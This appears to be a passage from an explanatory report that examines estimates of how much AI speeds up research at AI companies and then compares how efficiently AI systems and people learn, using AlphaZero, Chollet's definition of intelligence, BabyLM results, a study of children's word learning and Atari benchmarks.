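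METR (2026) had raised similar objections in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and the wording and coarseness of its questions, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Another problem is that working faster doesn't make the work more valuable to the same degree. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked people how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value. For example, someone who makes twelve charts in the time it used to take to make one has worked 12 times as fast, but the other eleven charts may not be useful.

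Staff reports can still be useful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain because the company had not made clear what it meant or how it had done the survey. But it also argues that a careful survey is one of the best ways to measure the effect of a model that outsiders can't use. The Slack polls were not a careful survey, so we can learn little from them except that staff find the models very useful.

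### The bottleneck calculation

A large gain in one part of a job can produce only a small gain in the whole. Suppose a researcher's project takes ten days, with five spent on coding and five on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the coding takes 0.625 days and the rest still takes five. The project now takes 5.625 days, so she works 1.78 times as fast.

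The general formula is

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − share) + share / speed-up of that part)

where the share is the fraction of the original time that the faster part took up. With a share of 0.5 and a speed-up of 8, this is 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or 1.78. If coding became instant, the project would still take five days, so the overall speed-up can never exceed 2. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law.

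It also shows how a doubling of progress and staff reports of a 12-fold gain could both be accurate. If staff were thinking of the half of their work that AI helps with most, a 12-fold gain there would make their work as a whole 1.85 times as fast.

Once coding takes up only a ninth of the researcher's time (0.625 of 5.625 days), making it even faster saves very little time. The next large gain has to come from AI that helps choose and interpret experiments. These tasks are less well specified, and benchmarks give us less information about how well models do them.

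### What if researchers change how they work?

The bottleneck calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reaches a higher estimate without this assumption. He starts from Anthropic's published figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. (Merging means adding new code to the shared version that everyone uses.) He concludes, under every economic model he considered, that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output.

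He starts from Anthropic's report of eight times as much *code*, whereas the bottleneck calculation has coding become eight times as *fast*. If every project still needed the same amount of code, a researcher who finished 1.78 times as many projects would write only 1.78 times as much code. An eightfold increase suggests that people are using much more code for each result.

One Anthropic researcher described why that might happen. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and with AI they try far more ideas. A researcher who once spent three days working out which of five ideas was most promising can now test all five, so the time she needs to think limits her less than it did.

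A standard economic model allows for this kind of replacement by multiplying the two inputs:

research output = code^share × other work^(1 − share)

The share is again the fraction of time spent on coding. The researcher spends half her time on coding and half on other work, so she now produces eight times as much code and does as much other work as before. Her output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83, which is above the old limit of 2. The table compares the two calculations when coding becomes eight times as fast.

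| Share of time spent coding | Same mixture for every project | Limit with instant coding | Researchers can change the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 75% | 2.91 | 4 | 4.76 |

The truth is probably between the two columns of results. Running five experiments can replace some of the thinking about which one to run, but somebody still has to understand the results.

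Kwa's estimate also assumes that AI-written code is as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, eight times as much code does only four times as much work, and the 2.83 in the table becomes 2. If it uses three times as many, the result is 1.63. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

Both calculations estimate how much researchers get done, not how fast models improve. Experiments need compute as well as people, so researchers with ten new ideas may have to wait for chips to test them. If researchers' work and compute contribute equally and we multiply them in the same way, a 2.83-fold increase in work with no extra compute speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.68. This is very close to the 1.7 implied by METR's estimates, but the shares here are invented, so the agreement shows only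 that METR's figure isn't an absurd result of an eightfold increase in code.

### How much of the research does AI lead?

Companies have also started to measure how much of their research their models can lead. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which it described in September, estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so mistakes they tend to make in judging their own work could affect the result.

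Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be higher, because people also use Claude for the work they lead themselves, or lower, if supervising Claude takes up much of the time it saves.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such extrapolations depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. We can see this by taking just the two published values and treating "below 1%" as 1%.

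| Assumed shape | Result |
|---|---|
| The share keeps doubling at the same rate | 100% in November 2026 |
| An S-shaped curve that flattens towards 100% | 90% in February 2027 |
| The same number of points every six months | 100% in early 2028 |

The first of these is hardly believable, but it fits the two values as well as the others do. The easiest work probably also came first, so the remaining work could take much longer than any of these curves suggest.

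OpenAI's data from its own research are less dramatic. In September, the company said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a person still had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

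This fits Naam's argument that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He finds a widening gap between benchmark-based forecasts and AI's performance on real research tasks. His argument also rests largely on OpenAI's internal data, and he uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published anything as detailed.

Naam's argument bears on whether the acceleration will continue. If models improve twice as fast on benchmarks but improve much less on the messy parts of research, their help with building the next model will grow more slowly than their scores. The work that benchmarks don't cover will then be the bottleneck, and the pace could level off at around twice the old rate. The argument doesn't refute METR's estimate, which is about a different company and well-specified tasks.

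METR raised the opposite possibility in its May review, criticising Anthropic for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Its November findings support that criticism. AI can speed up research a lot without leading most of it, so the finding that people still supervise nearly everything is not good evidence that the effect is small.

### How forecasters responded in November

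METR's report led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, according to thezvi. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

How much a forecaster should change a predicted date depends mostly on what they assumed before. For example, a milestone might be four years away at the old pace.

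| Speed-up, if it stays constant | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| 1.15 | 3.5 years |
| 1.3 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 2 years |
| 3 | 1.3 years |

Someone who expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 and now believes it is 2 should bring the date forward by more than a year, but someone who already assumed 2 has no reason to change it. Thezvi was in the second group and made only small changes, because he had already taken the companies' statements seriously. He also mentions a "naive extrapolation" in which AI fully automates its own development in less than a year. That extrapolation requires the speed-up to keep growing, which is a much stronger assumption than the constant rates in the table.

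A forecaster with a low earlier estimate also has good reasons to change it by less than the table suggests. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, and its estimate with all developers included was 1.4. A forecaster who gives equal weight to 1.3 and 2 would expect the milestone in about two and a half years, half a year later than one who accepts METR's central figure.

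Which evidence is most relevant also depends on the type of milestone. METR's estimate is directly relevant to a forecast about well-specified programming tasks, but if the forecast is about AI replacing most office workers, Naam's evidence from real research tasks seems at least as relevant. He draws the opposite conclusion from it, that forecasters should expect slower progress than they did before.

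## Decide what "learning faster than people" means

Whether a model learns faster than a person is a separate question from how fast models improve, and the answer depends on four choices:

- the level of skill that both have to reach
- the cost we count, such as practice, time on the clock, energy or money
- what each learner knows at the start
- who the learners are: one model or many copies of it, and a novice, a typical person or an expert

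Different choices can reverse the verdict even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### AlphaZero and the chess player

DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) built AlphaZero, a game-playing program, in 2017. It works very differently from today's language models, but we know a lot about how it learned. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its training. AlphaZero had the rules of chess but no advice on how to play well. It started with random moves, played against itself and learned from the results. Its training took 9 hours and 44 million games. Afterwards it played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and lost none.

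A person who plays ten games a day for 20 years plays 73,000 games. AlphaZero played about 600 times as many but finished in 9 hours. It therefore learned much faster than a person when measured in time, but much more slowly when measured in games.

AlphaZero played so many games because 5,000 chips played at the same time, while 64 others trained a single network on the results. The published figures are consistent with each other. If each chip played one game at a time, 44 million games in 9 hours comes to about 3.7 seconds a game. Silver and colleagues give the thinking time as 40 milliseconds a move, so a game would last about 92 moves, or 46 for each side, which is realistic.

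We could also add up the working time of all 5,064 chips, which comes to about 45,600 hours. If each of the person's games lasts half an hour, the person spends 36,500 hours at the board.

| Cost counted | AlphaZero | Person | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 44 million | 73,000 | Person, by about 600 to 1 |
| Time on the clock | 9 hours | 20 years | AlphaZero, by about 19,500 to 1 |
| Hours of work | 45,600 | 36,500 | Person, narrowly |

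The last row would go the other way if the person's games lasted 40 minutes.

These comparisons also ignore the level of skill. No human reaches AlphaZero's final level in any number of games, so at that level the person loses every comparison. At the person's own level, AlphaZero's disadvantage in games was smaller than 600 to 1, because it must have passed that level before its training ended. It overtook Stockfish, which already played better than any human, after 4 hours and roughly 19 million games, so its disadvantage was no more than about 260 to 1. To match the person game for game, it would have had to reach the person's level within its first 73,000 games, which it played in about 54 seconds. That seems very unlikely for a program that had been moving at random less than a minute earlier.

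### Which cost, and whose?

What we should measure depends on why we are comparing AI with people. If practice is scarce or dangerous, as in surgery, we should count attempts. Someone who needs a trained system by next week cares about elapsed time, and a company choosing between staff and software cares mostly about money.

Estimates of the energy a person uses to learn depend on whether they count the whole body or only the brain. *More than MACs* (2025) counts the whole body because it may help to gather the information we learn from. The paper multiplies the body's power, about 100 watts, by the time a person spends learning. Over 25 years this comes to about 22,000 kilowatt-hours, which the paper equates to training a language model with 10 billion weights. The brain uses only about a fifth of the body's energy, so counting it alone would make the person look about five times as efficient.

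A model can learn a game in few actions and still be expensive to run. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, counts only a player's actions in the game, so a model can reason at any length between moves without lowering its score. ARC Prize put the cost of GPT-6 Astra's run in the standard set-up at $26,000.

Unlike a person, a model can also be copied with everything it has learned. Suppose it costs $10 million to teach a model a job and $50,000 to teach a person. Teaching the model costs 200 times as much, but if its copies do the work of 1,000 people, the cost per worker is only $10,000. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The sample efficiency black hole* that this is why AI companies can make a profit from models that learn very inefficiently. The copies should therefore be counted when judging a claim about how cheaply a whole workforce can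 be trained, but not a claim about how well a model learns from experience.

Which people the model is compared with matters just as much. A model that needs ten rounds to learn a card game may beat a typical person who needs twenty but lose to an experienced card player who needs five. ARC Prize first compared models with the second-best human on each level of its own games, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, and later switched to the median player so that one lucky run would not set the standard.

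### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, tried to combine skill, experience and starting knowledge in one measure. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which means how well a learner turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. The full formula is long, but the contribution of each task is roughly

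efficiency = skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Skill is the level the learner reaches on the task, usually a fixed level that counts as solving it. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the learner had before it started. Experience is the relevant new information it received while learning, so repeating something it has already absorbed adds nothing.

Generalisation difficulty is how much the final test requires beyond what was enough for the practice problems. If a student practises on twenty sums and the test has the same twenty, the difficulty is zero, and so is the efficiency score. The difficulty is high if the test has problems of a kind the student has never seen.

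Chollet measures everything except skill by the length of computer programs. For example, the shortest program that plays a certain game well enough might be 1,000 bits long. If using everything in the learner's initial state shortens that to 900 bits, the learner's prior knowledge is 0.1, the fraction saved.

Suppose two people learn bridge to the same level, and one already plays whist, a similar game. We can set skill at 1 and generalisation difficulty at 0.4 for both.

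| Learner | Prior knowledge | Experience | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to card games | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Already plays whist | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

The newcomer scores higher because she reached the same level with less information in total, even though the whist player needs less experience and would seem the faster learner.

The complete measure averages such results over a range of tasks and gives more weight to the tasks we value more. A learner that reaches the required level only some of the time scores lower. The choice of tasks is partly a matter of opinion. Chollet thinks a comparison with people should use tasks that people can learn, since human intelligence is specialised. For example, we navigate well in two or three dimensions but can hardly do so in four.

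Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real person or model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. In practice, Chollet advises choosing tasks that both learners can master, fixing a skill level that both can reach, and making sure they start with similar knowledge, so that only their experience needs to be counted. The AlphaZero comparison follows only the first of these three recommendations.

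*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence is only this kind of efficiency, though it accepts that the two are connected. That dispute doesn't need settling here, because the claim is that AI learns faster, and Chollet's formula is useful for judging that even if intelligence is broader. The commentary also asks what "efficiency" means, which matters more for this claim. The formula counts only information, so AlphaZero doesn't score higher for finishing in nine hours. Chollet mentions computing power, time, energy and risk as other factors that one might reasonably include.

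### High skill can come from slow learning

A test score measures skill, which is only one part of the formula. A learner can get the same score from quick learning, a lot of practice or a large head start.

Chollet's clearest example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. When the public got to play against it, people who were not champions within days found ways to beat it reliably. They adapted to the program far faster than it had learned the game. The program also played only a restricted version of Dota 2, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

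He also describes a program that hardly learns. It stores every situation it has seen with a good response, and in a new situation it repeats the response stored for the most similar one. With enough examples, it could play any video game well. More examples would raise its score, but would not make it better at handling situations unlike those it had stored.

Handwriting recognition shows the same gap between skill and learning speed on a simpler task. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) describes networks that could read handwritten digits almost as accurately as people, with an error rate of 0.2%. The standard training set contains 6,000 images of each digit, whereas people can learn to recognise a character from an unfamiliar alphabet after seeing it once. A test on digits alone would therefore have shown almost equal accuracy without revealing that people need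 far fewer examples.

A model may also do well on a task because its training included something very similar. In that case it learned the skill earlier, and the test doesn't measure how much training that took. For example, if a model plays chess well the first time someone asks it to, we learn something about its skill but not how fast it learns chess.

### Nobody starts from scratch

A person who learns a new character from one example has already seen thousands of other characters and knows that people write them with pen strokes. If we count that history, the person has learned from far more than one example.

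Patel's example of a teenager learning to drive shows how large the difference can be. She needs about 20 hours of practice, but she has also spent 16 years watching objects move and stop. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 93,000 hours, so counting all of it makes her experience almost 5,000 times as large. Patel thinks that even counting those years, self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager. This may well be right, but companies also need their cars to drive much more safely than a teenager who has just passed her test.

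People also inherit some basic knowledge from evolution. According to Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that Chollet relies on, babies start out expecting objects to hold together and continue to exist, and some things, such as animals, to act towards goals. They also have a rough sense of small numbers and of space. A program without this knowledge has to learn it from data, which makes it look like a slower learner.

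Some people argue that it is unfair to compare a child's lifetime with a model's whole training, because evolution was a human equivalent of pre-training. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to contain anything like a trained model. It holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. He thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings for learning, and that people still acquire most of their knowledge after birth.

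This is a good argument against the idea that we inherit a large store of facts, but what we inherit could still be valuable, because a few good assumptions can save a learner a great deal of data. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) argues that evolution gives children expectations about what any language can be like, but no knowledge of a particular one. The researchers tried to give a model a similar advantage by training it on artificial sequences, each from a newly invented "language". The model could then pick up patterns in natural text it was given as input, although it had never trained on natural text. It learned from very little data if we count only the natural text, but from a great deal if we also count the artificial sequences.

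Chollet deals with evolution by separating inherited knowledge from inherited ways of learning. A fair comparison has to allow for inherited knowledge because it is a head start, but it should not deduct a good way of learning, which is part of the ability we are trying to measure. He admits that the boundary isn't sharp, and a child's expectations about language could fall on either side of it. Whether we conclude that the child is a better learner or only had a head start depends on how we classify those expectations.

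The allowance for evolution should also depend on the task. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) points out that children learn to speak without lessons but have to be taught to read, and that writing is only about 5,000 years old. Evolution can hardly have prepared us specifically for reading, so we rely on schooling, which passes on methods that took earlier generations a long time to develop.

Schooling also affects the chess example. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered the 12 most common human openings on its own. A human beginner can read about these in an afternoon, because other people played the games that revealed them. AlphaZero's 44 million games include all the play it needed to work everything out alone, so comparing them with the person's 73,000 leaves out the earlier human games that the person learned from.

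Modern language models have the opposite advantage, because they start a new task with knowledge from a huge amount of human writing. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pre-training can give a model the assumptions it needs to learn from a few examples. If such a model learns an invented puzzle in five attempts, we can say that it learned from few attempts, but not that it learned from scratch.

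Since there is no agreed way to count a learner's earlier experience, it is best to compare the learners twice, once counting from when they first see the task and once from birth or the start of training. If the same learner wins both times, prior knowledge matters less. If the winner changes, anyone claiming that one learns faster has to say which count they used.

### A form for a testable claim

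"AI learns faster than people" becomes testable if we fill in this sentence:

*This learner reaches this level on this task at this cost, starting from this knowledge, and these people need more.*

"AlphaZero learned chess faster than people" is too vague to be true or false, because it can reasonably mean different things. It could mean that AlphaZero took less time, which is true: a single network, trained on 5,064 chips and starting from the rules alone, overtook Stockfish in 4 hours, and human beginners need longer than that to reach even the level of a good club player. It could also mean that the network reached the level of a strong amateur in fewer games than a typical strong amateur has played, which is almost certainly false.

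We can do the same with a 2026 claim, reported by Live Science, that GPT-6 Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players in ARC Prize's games. The task is a set of unfamiliar games, the level of performance is completing them, effort is measured in actions, and the people are members of the public who had not seen the games before. The learner is GPT-6 Astra with a particular harness, since its score was much lower with another. Its starting knowledge is the hardest part to fill in, because outsiders can't see whether its training included similar games.

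The sentence also leaves out how long the skill lasts. If the model has to keep what it learns, as an employee does, the claim needs a second test later.

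## Compare learning from scratch: language and video games

Language and Atari video games are the two fields where researchers have worked hardest to train programs on about as much experience as a person gets. In both, the program starts with random weights, so it can't draw on earlier learning as a trained language model can.

### How much language does each learner get?

Adults speak about 1,537 words an hour to a young child, according to an estimate from transcripts of 42 children that Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, uses. With 12 waking hours a day, or about 365 a month, the total by age 13 is

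1,537 words × 365 hours × 156 months ≈ 88 million words

The amount children hear varies a lot between families. A child one standard deviation above the average hears 1.7 times the average, so totals between 50 and 150 million words are common. The calculation leaves out reading and assumes that the rate stays the same up to age 13, though Frank checked this only up to age three. The usual round figure is 100 million words, which The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes as close to what a child hears up to age 13.

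Few companies still publish how much text they train on, but Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, its 2025 family of open models. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that put 1 billion words through a model as 1.6 billion tokens. At 1.6 tokens a word, Qwen3's training text comes to 22.5 trillion words, which is 225,000 times what the child hears and would take a child about 3 million years to hear.

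The number of tokens per word makes little difference to the ratio. Large models often use about 1.3 tokens per English word, which gives a ratio of 277,000, while Frank's transcripts of family conversation need almost 2, which gives about 180,000. Both ratios are higher than the 10,000 to 100,000 in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) because companies now train on more text.

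But Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages, program code and mathematics, and the finished model knows far more than any 13-year-old, so it isn't 225,000 times slower than a child at learning language. To compare learning speed, we have to hold either the skill or the amount of text constant.

### What can a model learn from 100 million words?

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest for language models, limits how much text the models can learn from. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets this year's limits at 100 million words for one track and 10 million for another, and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Models may go over the text ten times, which is more repetition than most children get, so a model in the 100-million-word track can process a billion words.

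The 2025 round attracted 32 models and had mixed results. In BLiMP, a grammar test, a model has to give a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". Charpentier and colleagues report that some contest models did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which was trained on far more text. On GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, all the contest models scored below both Llama and people.

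Year-to-year progress was also slow. The organisers entered the winning method from 2024 as a baseline. In the 100-million-word track, it scored up to 63.0 on the language tasks, while the best new entry scored 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, a new entry beat the baseline by 58.3 to 57.3.

One entry from the 2026 round, *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, shows the gap between grammar and meaning more clearly. Its model learns during training how to split words into pieces, instead of using a fixed list. The table compares the model's best version for the 100-million-word track with the organisers' GPT-2 baseline.

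| Test | What it covers | Chance | GPT-2 baseline | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammar | 50% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| COMPS | Properties of things | 50% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| EWoK | Everyday knowledge | 50% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Entity tracking | Which object is in which box | 20% | 16.9% | 22.3% |

After a childhood's worth of text, the model has learned a good deal of grammar, but it does little better than chance at working out where an object is after someone has moved it. The last two rows may be less reliable, because *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes those tests as noisier than the others. But *Baby Scale* (2026), which trained models on what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months of age, points the same way. More of this speech improved the models' grammar at an acceptable rate, but it helped less with meaning and world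 knowledge than artificial training text did.

Wilcox (2025) concluded from the first BabyLM round that a model can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet by methods that resemble a child's. Song, Qian and colleagues ran the first Chinese contest and report in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) that the winning model had to predict both the text and the pronunciation of its words, which a child gets by listening.

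### The study of 1,841 children

In August 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that infants learn language far more efficiently than chatbots. The article draws on interviews in the magazine MIT Technology Review and cites no new study. Two months later, *Well, What Do You Know, There Is Hope for Humanity After All* (Kadish, 2026) called this an "MIT report" and described AI as "still essentially mute". Calling AI mute confuses skill with learning speed. Language models write fluently, but the experts interviewed said they need an enormous amount of text to learn how.

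Both articles quote Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford. He told the magazine that toddlers can produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, but GPT-2 trained on 30 million words produces nonsense. His paper on word learning, which appeared the same month, is the closest research to these reports.

Frank used data on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Their parents filled in a checklist of the words each child said, at least three times per child. He then fitted a model that amounts to

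odds of saying a word = a constant × age^κ

where the constant depends on the child and the word. If κ is 1, every word a child hears adds as much to its learning as the one before. If κ is higher, later experience counts for more.

In the five datasets, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. If an 18-month-old has a 10% chance of saying "spoon", the chance at 24 months would be 13% with κ at 1 and 78% with κ at 12. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

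For comparison, Frank trained 180 small GPT-2 models on transcripts of conversations with children, using from half a million words to 24 million, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. For these models, κ was about 1. Each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the error that more text could still remove, whether the model had seen a little text or a lot.

The most obvious objection is that the study measures what children say. A one-year-old may understand "spoon" but be unable to pronounce it, so part of the rise in κ could come from better control of speech. Children's memory and the speed at which they process words also improve at this age, and Frank accepts that the data can't show which of these is responsible. He also measured the models differently, by how well they predicted words. But when he analysed the children's data with the method he had used for the models, the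 children's κ was still far above 1.

The study also tested only small models of a 2019 design, so a newer design might behave differently. It doesn't measure the whole gap between children and models, but it offers a possible reason for it: children get better at learning words as they go along, and these models don't.

### Atari: from 926 hours to two

Experience is easier to compare in video games, because we can count how long a program and a person have played the same game. The modern history of game-learning programs starts with DQN, whose best-known version DeepMind published in 2015. DQN takes the last few screen images as input and estimates how many points each possible action will eventually bring. It stores its past moves and trains on them repeatedly, a method called experience replay.

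DQN played each game for 200 million frames, which is 926 hours at 60 frames a second. The professional games tester it competed with had about two hours of practice on each game, so DQN needed roughly 460 times as much play. Two hundred million frames became a standard length of training, as *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) notes.

Researchers later set a much stricter test, Atari 100k, in which a program gets 400,000 frames of each of 26 games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) equates 400,000 frames to 1.85 hours of play. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero was the first to beat the tester's average under this limit, with one five-hundredth of DQN's experience.

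EfficientZero learns to predict what will happen after each move. Before acting, it uses these predictions to work through possible sequences of moves without playing them, which replaces some play with computation. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, held the record in July 2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*. Two 2026 papers discussed below report scores for newer methods but leave EfficientZero V2 out of their tables, so they don't show whether it still leads.

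### What does "better than a person" mean here?

The points in one game aren't comparable with those in another, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

Pressing buttons at random scores 0%, and matching the human, usually DQN's tester, scores 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the tester's results for the 26 games. *NASDAQ* (2026) gives results for its own method, also called NASDAQ, and for DreamerV3, a well-known program from Google DeepMind. The table combines the results from both papers for the first nine games in alphabetical order.

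| Game | Random play | Human tester | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3, normalised | NASDAQ, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,118 | 13% | 14% |
| Amidar | 6 | 1,720 | 97 | 5% | 9% |
| Assault | 222 | 742 | 683 | 89% | 87% |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 1,062 | 10% | 13% |
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 398 | 52% | 3% |
| Battle Zone | 2,360 | 37,188 | 20,300 | 52% | 7% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 82 | 683% | 624% |
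| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 10 | 29% | 53% |
| Chopper Command | 811 | 7,388 | 2,222 | 21% | 15% |

DreamerV3 loses to the tester in eight of these nine games, but its mean over them is 106%, so a headline could say that it learns Atari games better than a person. The median is only 29%, and without Boxing the mean would be 34%. The median and the number of games won are therefore better checks than the mean on a claim that a program has reached "human level" on Atari. EfficientZero passes the median check, as its median over all 26 games was also slightly above 100%.

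Some games remain hard even for the newest methods. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) averages the estimates of several networks. This raises the score to 1,205 on Alien, still only about 14% of the tester's level, and to 292 on Amidar, about 17%.

The comparison also depends on which human is used. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that some programs with much longer training average over 10,000% of the two-hour human score and still fall far short of human world records. The record holders practiced for much more than two hours, so their records are a suitable standard for skill but a poor one for learning speed.

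Measured in hours of play, the best programs have caught up with a person who has two hours to learn. They started without the human tester's knowledge of what a ladder or a spaceship is, but their designers gave them some help. For example, the program in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) gets small grey images and repeats each action for four frames, choices that researchers had already found to work well on Atari.

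### Can more computing make up for less text?

Atari programs improved partly by doing more computation with each frame, and language models might improve by doing more with each word. Companies have a good reason to try this, because the compute they use for pre-training grows fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by only 3%, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

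The researchers gave their models 200 million tokens of web text, about 125 million words, and set no limit on computing power. The usual approach is to go over the text more times and use a larger model. This works until the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting new text.

They found two remedies. The first was much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training, which makes memorising harder. The best value for their largest models was 30 times the usual one. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Models that start from different random weights learn different patterns, so together they capture more of what is in the text. Averaging three models, each with 300 million weights, gave better results than the researchers estimated for a single model of unlimited size.

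They estimated that, with no limit on computing power, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two remedies combined. Running many models at once takes a lot of computing power, but they could train one small model to imitate eight and keep 83% of the benefit.

This would reduce Qwen3's ratio of 225,000 to about 44,000. Closing the rest of the gap would take six or seven more successive gains of the same size. Even the first gain is uncertain at this scale, because the researchers predicted it would persist with more text but did not test it on trillions of tokens.

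The paper also reports a larger gain of 17.5 times, but this does not apply to learning from scratch because the model had already learned from other text before it was trained further in mathematics. With 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, the paper's method beat ordinary training on 73 billion.

More computation doesn't always help, either. In 2025 the BabyLM organisers limited how many times a model could go through its training text, because extra passes had improved scores the year before. Under that limit, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between computing power and scores in the two text-only tracks.

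### Is the comparison fair to the model?

Some people argue, for several reasons, that the comparison makes models look too slow. The reason that shrinks the gap most is that a model learns far more subjects than any child. GPT-3 wrote fluent English in 2020 after training on about 300 billion tokens, or 190 billion words. That is about 1,900 childhoods of language, compared with 225,000 for Qwen3. So more than 99% of Qwen3's text wasn't needed for fluent English, and went towards other languages, wider knowledge and better reasoning.

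Even 1,900 is a rough guide, because GPT-3 knew more facts than a 13-year-old but made mistakes about everyday situations that a 13-year-old would not make. The BabyLM results suggest that current methods need more than one childhood of text, so the ratio for language alone is above 1 and could well be in the hundreds. The breadth of what models learn can't explain the whole gap, because Frank's models learned only from family conversation and still showed no sign of learning words faster as they went along.

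Another reply is that children also see and hear what people are talking about. Researchers at New York University tested how much this could help by training a model on video from a camera on one child's head. Genetic Literacy Project's *Teaching AI to learn language like a human child* (2024) gives the amount as more than 60 hours of footage with about 250,000 words, less than two weeks of what an average child hears. The model then had to match words with pictures. It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, according to Science News' *How do babies learn words?*

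That is impressive for so little speech, but the model learned to link words with pictures, not to hold a conversation. Adding images to training has not yet improved language skills in general. In the 2025 BabyLM round, the best models trained on images and text scored 55.8 on the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for those trained on text alone.

If we count sight as well as language, a child may have had more data than Qwen3. By 13, a child has been awake for about 57,000 hours, on Frank's assumption of 12 hours a day. At one megabyte a second, video of what the child saw would fill about 205 terabytes, while Qwen3's text, at roughly four bytes a token, would fill about 144. Most of the video would be repetitive, however, and sight can't be essential to learning language, because children who are born blind learn to speak too.

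Children also point, ask questions and drop things to see what happens, so they partly choose what they learn from. In a paper described in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue that people and animals combine learning by watching with learning by acting, while AI systems mostly keep the two separate. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* similarly attributes children's speed to how they learn rather than how much language they get.

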